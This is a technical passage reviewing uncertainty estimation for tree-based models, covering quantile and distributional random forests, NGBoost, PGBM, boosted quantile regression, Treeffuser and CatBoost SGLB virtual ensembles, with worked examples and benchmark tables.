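One problem is that the division depends on leaf size. When the trees for the six points kept splitting until each leaf held one distinct point, the variance between trees at x = 5.1 was 7.51 and the variance within leaves was zero. All the uncertainty would then count as knowledge uncertainty, even if the outcomes were pure noise.

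The variance within leaves can also be positive when there is no noise. Suppose every outcome equals x exactly and the three trees stay the same. The leaf {4, 5, 6} then has a variance of 2/3, and the average variance within the three leaves at x = 5 is 0.53. This variance arises because the true mean changes across each leaf, and more data with smaller leaves would remove it.

The variance between trees can even be smaller where there are no data. An input of x = 50 falls in the same leaves as x = 6, whose mean outcomes are 8, 12 and 9. The variance between trees is therefore 2.9, compared with 4.7 at x = 5, and the total variance is 8.6 instead of 13. So the forest's distribution is narrower at x = 50, far outside the data, than at x = 5, among the last few training points. Meinshausen says that the method can detect unusual outcomes but not unusual inputs. The consistency theorem does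 not extend to inputs outside the training range, so coverage there needs to be tested separately.

### Leaf size

Larger leaves include more distant training points. With a single leaf, every point has a weight of 1/6 and the variance is 16.6 at every x. This is the "climatological" forecast, which is equally wide for easy and hard cases. Very small leaves contain few outcomes for estimating a distribution. The estimated distribution at x = 5 has only three possible values, so its nominal 50% interval, from 6 to 12, contains 89% of the probability.

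Meinshausen required more than 10 points per leaf and found that other values made little difference. Kanazawa found that leaf size sometimes matters. On a concrete strength data set with about 1,000 observations, trees with at most 300 leaves gave intervals with nearly the stated coverage. When trees could have up to 500 leaves, the coverage of the narrower intervals departed from the stated level. Point predictions, however, were most accurate with no limit on the number of leaves. On a diabetes data set, the limit had no noticeable effect on coverage. Tuning a forest for its point predictions may therefore harm its intervals, so it makes sense to check the intervals separately.

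These experiments used what Kanazawa calls QRF++, a modified forest whose trees choose their splits differently. The standard version performed similarly on the same data.

### Splitting on the whole distribution

For a split that sends n_L of a node's n points to the left and n_R to the right, the usual criterion is

$$\frac{n_L n_R}{n^2}\,(\bar y_L-\bar y_R)^2 ,$$

the average reduction in squared error. It depends only on the difference between the two means. If the spread of the outcomes changes at some input value while the mean stays the same, a split there has no systematic advantage over a split on an irrelevant variable.

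Kanazawa simulated data with 40 inputs, only one of which affected the outcome. The outcome had a mean of zero everywhere, but its standard deviation was 1 when that input was negative and 3 when it was positive. With 1,500 training points, 100 trees and at least 30 points per leaf, a standard quantile forest estimated the 10% and 90% quantiles poorly.

A simple calculation shows how misleading the overall coverage could be. A forest that never split on the relevant input would mix both halves of the data and give an 80% interval of about ±2.6 everywhere. That interval would contain 80% of all outcomes, but 99% of those in the low-noise half and only 61% of those in the high-noise half.

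Kanazawa's remedy is to have the trees also predict cos(y/w) and sin(y/w) for three values of w. The algorithm rescales all the outcomes to similar variances and chooses splits that reduce their total squared error. This helps because a change in spread alters the mean of the cosine. With w = 1, the mean of cos(y) in the simulation is 0.61 on the quiet side and 0.01 on the noisy side. The modified forest estimated the quantiles accurately in this simulation and three others, including one in which the distribution changed from one peak to two with no change in mean or variance.

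Cevid and colleagues had already developed a more general version of this idea in *Distributional Random Forests* (2020). Their forests choose the split that makes the outcome distributions on its two sides most different. The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In practice, the algorithm replaces each outcome by a vector ψ(y) of sines and cosines with random frequencies and maximizes

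$$\frac{n_L n_R}{n^2}\,\big\|\bar\psi_L-\bar\psi_R\big\|^2 ,$$

where the two barred terms are the mean vectors on the left and right of the split. This is the usual criterion with ψ(y) in place of y. The trees then supply shared-leaf weights as before, and the method also works for several outcomes at once.

The estimated distribution does not show how far it might be from the true one. To address this, Näf, Emmenegger and colleagues worked out how the forest's estimates vary in large samples and developed a bootstrap method to approximate this variation (*Confidence and Uncertainty Assessment for Distributional Random Forests*, 2023).

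A criterion sensitive to every kind of change can miss a modest shift in the mean that the usual criterion would find, because in a node with few points the sample means of the sines and cosines also differ by chance. *Distributional Split Criteria for Random Forests* (Koemen, 2026) measured this trade-off by changing only the split criterion and keeping even the random seeds the same. The table shows the results for honest forests with a single outcome, over ten runs per data set.

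| Data | Change in CRPS with MMD splits | Runs in which MMD splits were better |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated: the mean shifts | +0.0001 | 3 |
| Simulated: the standard deviation doubles | −0.0105 | 10 |
| Simulated: the shape changes, with the same mean | −0.0033 | 10 |
| California house prices | −0.0029 | 10 |
| Robot-arm movements | +0.0001 | 4 |
| Quality of white wine | +0.0011 | 1 |
| Diabetes (300 training points) | +0.0176 | 5 |

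Negative numbers mean the MMD splits did better. The diabetes result is too noisy to mean much, because its standard error is twice the difference. For house prices, the advantage was already present with 2,000 training points and persisted up to 16,000, so Koemen attributes it to real changes in the distribution and not just to the amount of data.

Koemen recommends the usual mean splits as the default for a single outcome, and MMD splits if the spread or shape clearly changes with x or there are several outcomes. In one simulation with several outcomes, only the correlation between them changed with x. Mean splits can't detect such a change, and MMD splits gave better joint predictions in every run.

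### Intervals from the errors of nearby points

A quantile forest builds its interval from the outcomes of the neighbours, which differ partly because the true mean differs from point to point. Another option is to use the errors that the forest made at those neighbours. Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025), in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, do this in a method called RF-FIRE, which works as follows:

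1. Compute the out-of-bag error of every training point (its outcome minus its out-of-bag prediction).
2. Find the training points nearest to the new input. Nearness is the shared-leaf weight, with bootstrap copies counted.
3. Take the lower and upper quantiles of these neighbours' errors and add them to the new prediction.

For example, if the prediction is 7 and the 5% and 95% quantiles of the neighbours' errors are −3 and 4, the 90% interval runs from 4 to 11. The errors include both noise and the forest's mistakes about the mean, so both affect the interval's width. Brophy and Lowd also find neighbours through shared leaves, but in boosted trees.

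The number of neighbours determines how local the interval is. If every training point counts as a neighbour, all intervals have the same width. Rhodes and colleagues use all points with a positive weight by default and report that about 200 neighbours were generally enough to reach the intended coverage.

They tested the method on the 35 data sets of OpenML-CTR23, a public collection of regression problems, at coverage levels of 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. The baselines were quantile regression forests and constant-width intervals from all the out-of-bag errors. Their measure, the balanced interval score, is

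$$\frac{1}{\text{width}\times\big(1+|\text{coverage}-\text{target}|\big)},$$

and higher is better. RF-FIRE had an average score of 1.971, against 1.847 for the constant-width intervals and 1.759 for quantile forests.

This is weak evidence that RF-FIRE's intervals are better, because the score penalizes missed coverage very lightly. If outcomes are normally distributed and the target coverage is 90%, an interval that contains only 80% of outcomes is 22% narrower than a correct one and scores 17% higher, which is more than RF-FIRE's 12% lead over quantile forests. An interval of almost no width can have an arbitrarily high score. Rhodes and colleagues do not report coverage and width separately for the three methods, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from intervals that are too narrow. The interval score, which is proper, would have been a safer choice.

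### Forests and boosted distributions in conflict forecasting

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) compares quantile forests and distributional forests with NGBoost, a boosted model that outputs the parameters of a chosen distribution. The models forecast monthly deaths from armed conflict up to a year ahead for 13,110 map cells in Africa and the Middle East. In an average month of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of the cells had any such deaths.

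Because so many cells have no deaths, the forecast has two stages. A classifier estimates the probability of any deaths, and a regression model trained only on cells with deaths estimates the distribution of the death count. The forecast consists of 1,000 possible outcomes. If the classifier gives a probability of 3%, about 30 of them come from the regression model and the rest are zero.

For each forecast horizon, an automated procedure chose the regression method with the lowest CRPS in cross-validation. It chose NGBoost for 75% of the models that covered the whole area and 80% of the regional ones. The complete system for the whole area had a lower CRPS than all five simple benchmarks in each of the six test years. In 2018, for instance, it scored 0.130, while a forecast of zero deaths everywhere scored 0.144.

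Mittermaier and colleagues do not give separate scores for the three regression methods, so the size of NGBoost's advantage is unknown. The selection may also have favoured NGBoost because it minimized the CRPS during training and the forests did not. Its log-normal distribution may have helped too, since the long upper tail allows for more deaths than occurred in any cell of the training data, while both kinds of forest can only reuse death counts from that data.

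## NGBoost and PGBM: boosted trees that output a mean and a variance

A quantile forest can build a distribution from its leaves because they contain past outcomes, but the leaves of a boosted model contain residuals, the errors left over from earlier fitting. In the two-tree boosted model for the six points, the second tree puts points 5 and 6 in one leaf, which holds their residuals, −0.25 and 5.75, instead of their outcomes, 6 and 12. Pooling the contents of the leaves at x = 5, as a quantile forest does, would give a distribution centred near 3, although the model predicts 7.6. The training residuals also shrink as boosting continues, so the leaves of late trees can show almost no noise even when the data are noisy.

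Squared error does not help either. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the negative log-likelihood of an outcome y is

$$\log\sigma+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\log 2\pi .$$

If σ is constant across inputs, the same means minimize both the total and the squared error, whatever the value of σ. Training on squared error therefore fits only the mean.

NGBoost boosts the standard deviation σ along with the mean. PGBM trains an ordinary boosted model and computes a variance from the residuals in its leaves.

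### NGBoost: boosting the parameters of a distribution

Duan, Avati and colleagues (2019), in *NGBoost*, let the user choose a family of distributions and a proper score, such as the NLL or the CRPS. The model then predicts the parameters of the distribution at each x. For a normal distribution, these are μ and log σ (the logarithm keeps σ positive). Training works as follows:

1. Fit one distribution to all the training outcomes and use it as the starting prediction for every point.
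2. For each point, compute the gradient of the score, which shows how the score changes with each parameter.
3. Fit one tree per parameter to these gradients.
4. Find a common step size for all the trees of this round, starting at 1 and halving it until the total score improves.
5. Multiply the trees' outputs by the step size and a small learning rate, subtract them from the parameters and return to step 2.

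The ordinary gradient of the NLL is (μ − y)/σ² for the mean and 1 − ((y − μ)/σ)² for log σ. NGBoost uses the natural gradient instead, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution, not by how much it changes the parameters. Moving the mean by 1 matters a great deal if σ is 0.1 and hardly at all if σ is 100. The correction is to multiply the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information, a matrix that expresses this sensitivity. For μ and log σ, the matrix has 1/σ² and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, write out the result:

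$$\left(\mu-y,\;\; \tfrac12-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)^2\right).$$

Suppose the current prediction for a point has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and the outcome is 3. The natural gradient with respect to (μ, log σ) is then (−3, −4). Both parameters should rise, because the outcome is above the mean and further from it than σ suggests. If the trees reproduced these values exactly, a step size of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 would raise μ to 0.3 and log σ to 0.4, making σ about 1.5. The NLL would fall from 5.4 to 3.0. A learning rate of 1 would raise σ to about 55, so small steps are essential.

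In the six-point example, every point starts with a mean of 4.5 and a σ of 4.1. For the point with outcome 6 at x = 4, the ordinary gradient is (−0.09, 0.86), so a step along it mainly narrows the distribution and hardly moves the mean. The natural gradient is (−1.5, 0.43). Duan and colleagues found the same problem with ordinary gradients on artificial data. Points that happened to lie near the starting mean dominated training, and the model overfitted them while underfitting the rest.

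### How NGBoost performs

Duan and colleagues tested NGBoost on ten standard data sets with 308 to 515,345 points. They used normal distributions, trees of depth three and the NLL as the score. In each run, they held out 10% of the data for testing and used a fifth of the rest to choose the number of boosting rounds, with 20 runs on most data sets.

NGBoost's NLL was the best, or within the standard errors of the best, on five data sets, all with fewer than 1,600 points. The competitors included neural networks, a Gaussian process and a forest that fits a normal distribution in each leaf. The paper also compares NGBoost with a version that uses the ordinary gradient instead of the natural one, and with a model that has a constant variance. The table shows some of these results, along with the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of NGBoost's mean and of standard gradient boosting.

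| Data set | NLL: NGBoost | NLL: ordinary gradient | NLL: constant variance | RMSE: NGBoost | RMSE: standard boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 0.20 | 3.29 | 2.02 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 3.94 | 3.22 | 5.06 | 4.46 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | −0.49 | −0.52 | −0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Power plant | 2.79 | 3.79 | 2.66 | 3.79 | 3.01 |
| Protein | 2.81 | 3.04 | 2.86 | 4.33 | 3.95 |
| Song year (MSD) | 3.43 | 3.60 | 3.63 | 8.94 | 8.73 |

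The natural gradient gave a better NLL than the ordinary gradient on nine of the ten data sets. With the ordinary gradient, a varying σ did worse than a constant one on seven of them, so letting σ vary helps only if the training method fits it well.

However, NGBoost's point predictions were less accurate, with an RMSE 2% to 26% higher than that of standard boosting on nine data sets. On the tenth, both RMSEs rounded to zero. The first component of the natural gradient is the same residual as in least-squares boosting, so the target for the mean trees does not explain the gap. More likely causes are the shared step size and the number of rounds, which Duan and colleagues chose for the NLL, and lighter tuning, which they mention themselves. The implementation also matters. Malinin and colleagues used the same natural gradient in CatBoost, a widely used boosting library, and reached an RMSE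 of 3.55 on the power plant data and 3.92 on the protein data, but 0.82 on the yacht data.

NGBoost did much worse in a later benchmark, Koemen's (2026) *Conditioning Tree-Based Diffusions and Flows for Probabilistic Tabular Regression*, which compared nine methods on eleven data sets. It had the worst average rank on both CRPS and the coverage of 95% intervals. Its coverage was off by 9.8 percentage points on average. Coverage can exceed 95% by at most 5 points, so an average error of that size must come largely from intervals that were too narrow. One possible reason is that NGBoost fits σ to the training residuals, which are too small if the mean has overfitted. The comparison was not strictly even, because Koemen tuned NGBoost and the other outside methods with 25 trials each and the tree-based diffusion models with 40.

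### PGBM: a variance for every leaf

Sprangers, Schelter and de Rijke (2021), in *Probabilistic Gradient Boosting Machines for Large-Scale Probabilistic Regression*, keep the usual training on squared error, so there is only one series of trees. Their method, PGBM, treats the output of each leaf as a random quantity. For a training point with current prediction ŷ, the gradient of the squared error is g = ŷ − y, the residual with its sign reversed. If leaf j contains n_j points whose gradients have the mean ḡ_j and the sample variance s_j², the leaf's output has the estimated mean and variance

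$$\mu_j=\frac{\bar g_j}{1+\lambda/n_j},\qquad \sigma_j^2=\frac{s_j^2}{(1+\lambda/n_j)^2},$$

where λ is a constant that shrinks the output of small leaves. Other loss functions add terms for the variation of the second derivative. To predict at x, PGBM goes through the trees in order and updates a running mean and variance:

$$\mu^{(k)}=\mu^{(k-1)}-\alpha\mu_j,\qquad \big(\sigma^{(k)}\big)^2=\big(\sigma^{(k-1)}\big)^2+\alpha^2\sigma_j^2-2\alpha\rho\,\sigma^{(k-1)}\sigma_j .$$

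Here α is the learning rate and ρ an assumed correlation between the running prediction and the output of the next tree.

In the two-tree model, α is 0.5 and λ is zero. In the first tree, the leaf containing x = 5 has residuals of 1.5, 1.5 and 7.5, with a sample variance of 12. In the second tree, the residuals in the leaf containing x = 5 have a sample variance of 18. If the running variance starts at zero and ρ is zero, it becomes 3 after the first tree and 7.5 after the second. The prediction is 7.6, with a standard deviation of 2.7. With ρ = 0.05, the final variance is 7.1.

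A positive ρ lowers the variance because later trees correct earlier errors: if the running prediction happens to be too high, the next tree subtracts more. The effect is small in two trees but decisive in hundreds. Suppose every leaf at x has the same standard deviation s. Without a correlation, the variance grows by α²s² with every tree and never stops growing. With a positive ρ, the two added terms eventually cancel, and the standard deviation levels off at

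$$\sigma=\frac{\alpha s}{2\rho}.$$

Doubling ρ thus halves the final standard deviation. Sprangers and colleagues found that values of ρ between 0.02 and 0.07 usually worked well, and used log₁₀(n)/100 as the default, where n is the number of training points. For 1,000 points and a learning rate of 0.1, the default ρ is 0.03 and the standard deviation approaches 1.7s as trees are added. With ρ = 0, it would be 4.5s after 2,000 trees.

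The user can tune ρ and choose the shape of the distribution without refitting the trees. On most of the data sets, normal, logistic, Laplace and Student's t distributions had almost the same CRPS on validation data, so tuning ρ was more useful than changing the shape.

### PGBM against NGBoost

Sprangers and colleagues followed the NGBoost protocol on the same ten data sets, using normal distributions for both methods. PGBM's CRPS was about 15% lower than NGBoost's on average, and it was lower on every data set except the song data, where PGBM scored 4.78 and NGBoost 4.75. PGBM's RMSE was almost 20% lower than NGBoost's on average and about 3% higher than that of LightGBM, a standard boosting library.

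PGBM's CRPS advantage over NGBoost seems to come mostly from a better mean rather than a better spread. Its CRPS was 30% lower on the concrete data and 10% lower on the power plant data, and its RMSE was 28% and 9% lower. Both methods could use up to 2,000 trees, but PGBM's learning rate was 0.1 and NGBoost's was 0.01, so NGBoost may not have finished learning the mean.

PGBM can be much faster on large data sets. On 10.5 million points, training took 316 seconds with a graphics processor, compared with 13 hours for NGBoost, which could not use one. Without the graphics processor, PGBM needed 9 hours. NGBoost was faster on the smallest data set in the timing test. Sprangers and colleagues call the extra computation for the leaf variances negligible, but their trees had at most 16 leaves. Brophy and Lowd, who later compared PGBM with other methods on 22 data sets, point out that the leaf statistics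 can require a lot of computation as the number of leaves grows.

### What the two variances leave out

NGBoost's σ describes how outcomes scatter around the predicted mean. It doesn't include uncertainty about the function itself, so Malinin and colleagues say that such models capture only data uncertainty. In practice σ also absorbs some of the mean's error on the training points, but the model has no mechanism that makes σ grow where there are no training points. A model fitted to the six points would give x = 50 exactly the same μ and σ as x = 6.

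*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) includes a boosted model that tries to add the missing term for knowledge uncertainty. It predicts the four parameters of a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which describes uncertainty about the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The data uncertainty is β/(α − 1), and the knowledge uncertainty is that quantity divided by λ, where α, β and λ are three of the predicted parameters. But different pairs of β and λ can give the same distribution for the outcome, so a good score on outcomes does not show that the model has divided the uncertainty correctly.

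PGBM's variance is harder to interpret. PGBM uses s_j² for each leaf, whereas the sampling variance of the leaf's mean, which the name "stochastic leaf" suggests, would be about s_j²/n_j, where n_j is the number of points in the leaf. A leaf with 10 points and one with 10,000 therefore have nearly the same variance if their residuals are equally scattered, although knowledge uncertainty should be much larger in the small leaf.

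At most, PGBM's variance measures how scattered the training residuals are in the leaves that x falls into, on a scale set by ρ. It isn't a clean estimate of noise either, since residuals in a wide leaf differ partly because the true mean changes across the leaf, and residuals in late trees may be small because the model has overfitted. If ρ is tuned on held-out outcomes, the scale will suit the total uncertainty on similar data. Sprangers and colleagues have no error bounds for the variance estimate, and they expect that letting ρ vary between trees and points would improve it.

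### Boosting without a chosen distribution

Both methods also depend on an assumed shape for the distribution. PGBM provides only a mean and a variance, and NGBoost requires the user to choose a distribution family before training, such as the log-normal that Mittermaier and colleagues used for conflict deaths.

Boosted quantile regression avoids this choice by predicting quantiles directly. It minimizes the quantile loss from the previous section, usually called the pinball loss in this field. For the 90% quantile, each outcome above the current estimate pushes it up with a weight of 0.9, and each outcome below pushes it down with a weight of 0.1. The pushes balance when 10% of outcomes lie above the estimate. The pinball loss averaged over a fine, even grid of quantiles is proportional to the CRPS.

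Fitting many quantiles separately requires many trees, and the fitted quantiles can cross. In *Parallel gradient boosting for flexible estimation of conditional distributions*, Chapelle, Vayatis and colleagues (2026) fitted 20 quantiles to simulated data with XGBoost, and more than half of them crossed another quantile. Training for 128 quantiles took over 50 times as long as for one. They instead grow one tree per round for all the quantiles and give each leaf a separate output for each quantile. With this method, no quantiles crossed in the simulation, and the test error on baseball salary data was similar to XGBoost's.

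Other work makes shared trees possible in XGBoost. The library normally uses the second derivative of the loss, which is zero for the pinball loss, so *Composite Quantile Regression With XGBoost Using the Novel Arctan Pinball Loss* (2024) replaces the loss with a smooth approximation. *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (2026) reports almost no quantile crossings with shared trees, even on test data from new regions, where quantiles from separate trees often crossed. According to the paper, too much smoothing biases the quantiles.

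*Treeffuser* (Beltran-Velez, Grande and colleagues, 2024) instead generates possible outcomes with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, but uses boosted trees in place of a neural network. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to the outcomes, and the trees learn to predict that noise from the noisy outcome, the noise level and x. To generate an outcome at x, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in about 50 steps. Repeating this many times gives a sample from the predictive distribution, which can have several peaks or a long tail.

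Treeffuser had the lowest or tied-lowest CRPS on nine of ten data sets, and beat NGBoost on all eight where NGBoost ran successfully. Its drawback is slow sampling, as Koemen's benchmark shows. In the table, CRPS skill is the proportion by which a method reduces CRPS relative to the climatological forecast, so higher is better. DiffGBM is Koemen's extension of Treeffuser, with one version tuned for accuracy and another designed for speed. The times are averages over ten data sets, with 200 samples per test point.

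| Method | CRPS skill | Error in 95% coverage (points) | Training (s) | Sampling (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost | 0.626 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 0.04 |
| Boosted quantile regression | 0.694 | 4.3 | 69.3 | 0.3 |
| Treeffuser | 0.699 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 182.7 |
| DiffGBM, accurate version | 0.725 | 3.7 | 26.9 | 296.1 |
| DiffGBM, fast version | 0.707 | 2.1 | 25.8 | 35.5 |

Choosing a suitable distribution family can close much of the gap. Beltran-Velez and colleagues also forecast daily unit sales of 1,000 Walmart products, and gave NGBoost a Poisson distribution, which is designed for counts. Its CRPS was 0.686, compared with 0.644 for Treeffuser and 0.711 for quantile regression. When they used the forecasts to decide how much stock to buy, simulated profits were similar for NGBoost and Treeffuser, and lower for quantile regression.

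## CatBoost ensembles: uncertainty from disagreement between boosted models

NGBoost's σ doesn't include uncertainty about the predicted mean. Malinin and colleagues estimate that uncertainty by training several boosted models, each predicting a mean and a σ, and measuring how much their predictions differ. CatBoost includes their method.

If model m of M predicts a normal distribution with mean μ_m and variance σ_m² at x, the uncertainty splits into

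$$\text{total}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{knowledge}} .$$

Suppose three models predict means of 10, 12 and 14 and variances of 4, 4 and 7. The data uncertainty is then 5 and the knowledge uncertainty is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67, so the total variance is 7.67. The total is the variance of an outcome drawn from one of the three models, chosen at random. CatBoost's documentation page *Uncertainty* gives the same formulas.

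The variance split ignores the shape of the combined distribution. If one model is almost certain the value is 0 and another is almost certain it is 10, the total variance is about 25, the same as for a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. Malinin and colleagues use entropy instead for classification, but for regression this would require the entropy of a mixture of normal distributions, which has no convenient formula.

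A quantile forest's variance splits in the same way, but its members are single trees, while each member of a CatBoost ensemble is a complete boosted model. The meaning of the models' disagreement still depends on what made them differ. Without randomness in training, the models would be identical and the knowledge uncertainty would be zero everywhere.

### Two ways to make the models differ

Stochastic gradient boosting (SGB) fits each new tree to a random subset of the training data, half of it in these experiments. An SGB ensemble consists of several models trained this way with different random seeds. Malinin and colleagues point out that these models are not guaranteed to differ by the right amount.

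A simplified case suggests that models trained with different seeds may differ far too little. Suppose there are 100 training points whose outcomes have a variance of 1, and the trees never split, so the model only estimates the mean outcome. The sampling variance of that mean is 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.1, each tree moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the mean of a random half of the points. After many trees, predictions from different seeds have a variance of about 0.0005, which is a twentieth of the sampling variance. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would be a two-hundredth. The variance between seeds is this small because every model ends up using all the data, and boosting averages over many random halves.

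Real trees also differ in where they split, which adds disagreement. But the models are all trained on the same data set, so the spread of their predictions reflects the randomness of training, much like the spread of the trees within a forest.

Stochastic gradient Langevin boosting (SGLB), the method of Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova (2020), in *SGLB*, adds a controlled amount of noise instead. It changes ordinary boosting in two ways:

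- Before computing the leaf outputs, the algorithm adds independent normal noise to the gradient of every training point. It draws separate noise for choosing the splits.
- Before adding the new tree, it multiplies the current model by 1 − γα, where α is the learning rate and γ a small constant. This pulls all predictions slightly towards zero.

To sample from a posterior, Malinin and colleagues set γ to 1/(2n) for n training points. The matching noise in Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova's formula has variance 2/α, so a smaller learning rate requires more noise per tree.

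In the simplified case with α = 0.1, the noise has a variance of 20 per point, or 0.2 after averaging over the 100 points in the leaf. Each round adds 0.1² × 0.2 = 0.002 to the variance of the prediction, while the pull towards the mean removes 19% of the variance already there. These effects balance when the variance is 0.0105, close to the 0.01 that a Bayesian analysis would give for the mean with an outcome variance of 1 and a flat prior.

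### What the posterior claim covers

A Bayesian posterior weights each possible model by its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the observed outcomes. Malinin and colleagues show that the long-run distribution of SGLB models has this form. Ten SGLB models with different seeds would then be ten draws from the posterior, and their disagreement would estimate its spread.

The result holds only in the limit where the learning rate goes to zero and the number of trees grows faster than the learning rate shrinks. Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova say their analysis gives no insight into the speed of convergence. In the simplified case, 37% of the distance between the starting value and the mean would remain after 1,000 trees at a learning rate of 0.001. Malinin and colleagues used 1,000 trees and chose the learning rate from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so some of their models may have been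 far from the limit.

The user does not choose the prior either. It is a normal distribution over the leaf outputs, and its covariance depends on which trees the algorithm would build from pure noise. Changing the tree depth or the split rule therefore changes the prior, and it is hard to write down.

The convergence theorem also assumes a loss whose slope is bounded. The negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution violates this assumption because its slope keeps growing as the outcome moves away from the mean. The regression models also follow the natural gradient, while the theorem assumes the ordinary one. The Bayesian argument is therefore a good motivation for using SGLB in regression, but not a guarantee.

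In the experiments, SGB and SGLB ensembles performed almost equally well. The models in one type of ensemble could still disagree more than those in the other, because the tests measured only how well the uncertainty estimates rank inputs, and multiplying every estimate by 20 would not change the ranking.

### Virtual ensembles

Ten models take about ten times as much computation as one. A virtual ensemble gets all its members from a single SGLB model by using different numbers of its trees. From a model with 1,000 trees, Malinin and colleagues use the first 550 trees as one member, the first 600 as the next, and so on up to all 1,000. They leave out versions with 500 or fewer trees because the posterior result applies only after many rounds.

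Predicting with the whole ensemble takes no longer than predicting with the full model. The algorithm already adds up the trees in order, so it only has to store a partial sum for each member and correct it for the later shrinkage. CatBoost's *virtual_ensembles_predict* function uses ten members by default. It returns the mean prediction and the knowledge uncertainty, plus the data uncertainty if the model also predicts a variance.

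The weakness is that neighbouring members are nearly the same model. The version with 600 trees contains all 550 trees of the one before it. In the simplified case, the correlation between versions 50 trees apart is below 0.01 at a learning rate of 0.1, but rises to 0.61 at a rate of 0.01 and 0.95 at 0.001.

Correlated members stay close together, so their spread understates the posterior variance. The spread of ten independent models would average 90% of that variance, because it is measured around their own mean rather than the posterior mean. For ten virtual members, the figure is 67% with a learning rate of 0.01 and 15% with 0.001, even if the model has settled into its long-run distribution. In practice, it should be even lower at the same learning rate, because a fine detail of the function can change only when a tree happens to split in the right place. Malinin and colleagues found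 far lower knowledge uncertainty for virtual than for real ensembles on artificial data.

### Ranking errors

An uncertainty estimate should be high where the prediction is likely to be wrong. Malinin and colleagues tested this with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 100 for a perfect ranking of the errors and 0 for a random one. They evaluated ensembles of ten models, each with 1,000 trees, on the same ten regression data sets as Duan and colleagues. The table shows the results for SGLB.

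| Data set | Single model | Ensemble: total | Ensemble: knowledge | Virtual: total | Virtual: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 45 | 45 | 37 | 46 | 38 |
| Concrete | 41 | 42 | 27 | 41 | 25 |
| Energy | 56 | 56 | 31 | 62 | 54 |
| Robot arm | 59 | 59 | 19 | 58 | 35 |
| Naval | 76 | 82 | 56 | 81 | 69 |
| Power plant | 32 | 33 | 9 | 32 | 13 |
| Protein | 48 | 50 | 29 | 48 | 12 |
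| Wine | 32 | 32 | 19 | 32 | 9 |
| Yacht | 88 | 88 | 78 | 88 | 66 |
| Song year | 62 | 63 | 30 | 62 | 25 |

An ensemble of ten models ranked errors barely better than a single model. The naval data were the only clear exception, and on eight classification data sets the difference was at most one point. Total uncertainty ranked errors better than knowledge uncertainty on every data set, often by a wide margin, which makes sense because test errors can come from noise as well as from lack of knowledge.

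Malinin and colleagues offer two explanations for the small benefit of ensembles. One is that a boosted model is already an ensemble of trees. The other is that knowledge uncertainty was much smaller than data uncertainty in their artificial examples, so adding it barely changed the total. The second seems more convincing for the ranking of errors, because if the data uncertainty is 5 and the knowledge uncertainty 0.05, the order of the totals depends almost entirely on the data uncertainty. The first seems weaker because the trees of a boosted model correct one another, so they do not provide the information that several separate models would.

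On five data sets, knowledge uncertainty from the virtual ensemble ranked errors better than knowledge uncertainty from the real ensemble, most clearly on the energy and robot-arm data. The virtual members are truncated versions of one model, and they differ most where training is still changing the prediction, which may be the hard cases. If so, the virtual estimate partly measures how incomplete the training is for each case.

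Malinin and colleagues divided a random forest of 1,000 trees into ten groups of 100 and measured the variance between the groups' predictions. This variance scored 53 on the Boston data and 33 on the robot-arm data, compared with 37 and 19 for the knowledge uncertainty of the SGLB ensemble. Ten separate forests gave similar results to the ten groups, because the trees of a forest do not build on one another.

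Ensembles also barely improved accuracy. The RMSE of SGB fell from 3.55 to 3.52 on the power plant data and stayed at 5.21 on the concrete data. The NLL improved more, for example from 2.73 to 2.61 on the protein data and from 0.41 to 0.27 on the yacht data. Malinin and colleagues note that an average of boosted models is a larger sum of trees, so the gain may come from the extra trees rather than from better uncertainty estimates.

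Virtual ensembles had a higher RMSE than the single SGLB model on all nine data sets where the rounded values differ. On the yacht data, it rose from 0.84 to 0.97. The average includes models with little more than half of their trees, so it is safer to take the prediction from the full model and only the uncertainty from the truncated ones. Knowledge uncertainty was more useful for flagging unfamiliar inputs than for ranking errors, although virtual ensembles were worse than real ones at flagging such inputs.

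### Later ways of sampling boosted models

In *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification in Gradient Boosting via Cyclical Gradient MCMC*, Tan, Huertas and Zhao try to make the members of a virtual ensemble less alike. They multiply the gradients by a factor that starts high, for example at 10, falls to 1 over a cycle of perhaps 200 trees, and then jumps back up. The large gradients at the start of a cycle push the model away from its previous state. They take one member from the end of each cycle, when the noise is again large relative to the gradients.

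They tested it on a classification task, predicting the type of precipitation from 200,000 weather records. It scored 53.6 on a combined measure of accuracy and how well knowledge uncertainty ranked the errors, compared with 52.6 for the ordinary virtual ensemble and 54.3 for ten separate models. Ranking errors by total uncertainty again did better, with a score of about 57 for every method.

Weaker correlation between the members is the more likely reason that an ensemble of SGLB models improves on a single one in Tan and colleagues' weather task. They argue that a single model gets stuck on one of several peaks of the posterior, but this is doubtful for that task. In Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova's analysis, a boosted model is a linear function of its leaf outputs. Since the usual classification loss is convex, the posterior then has only one peak.

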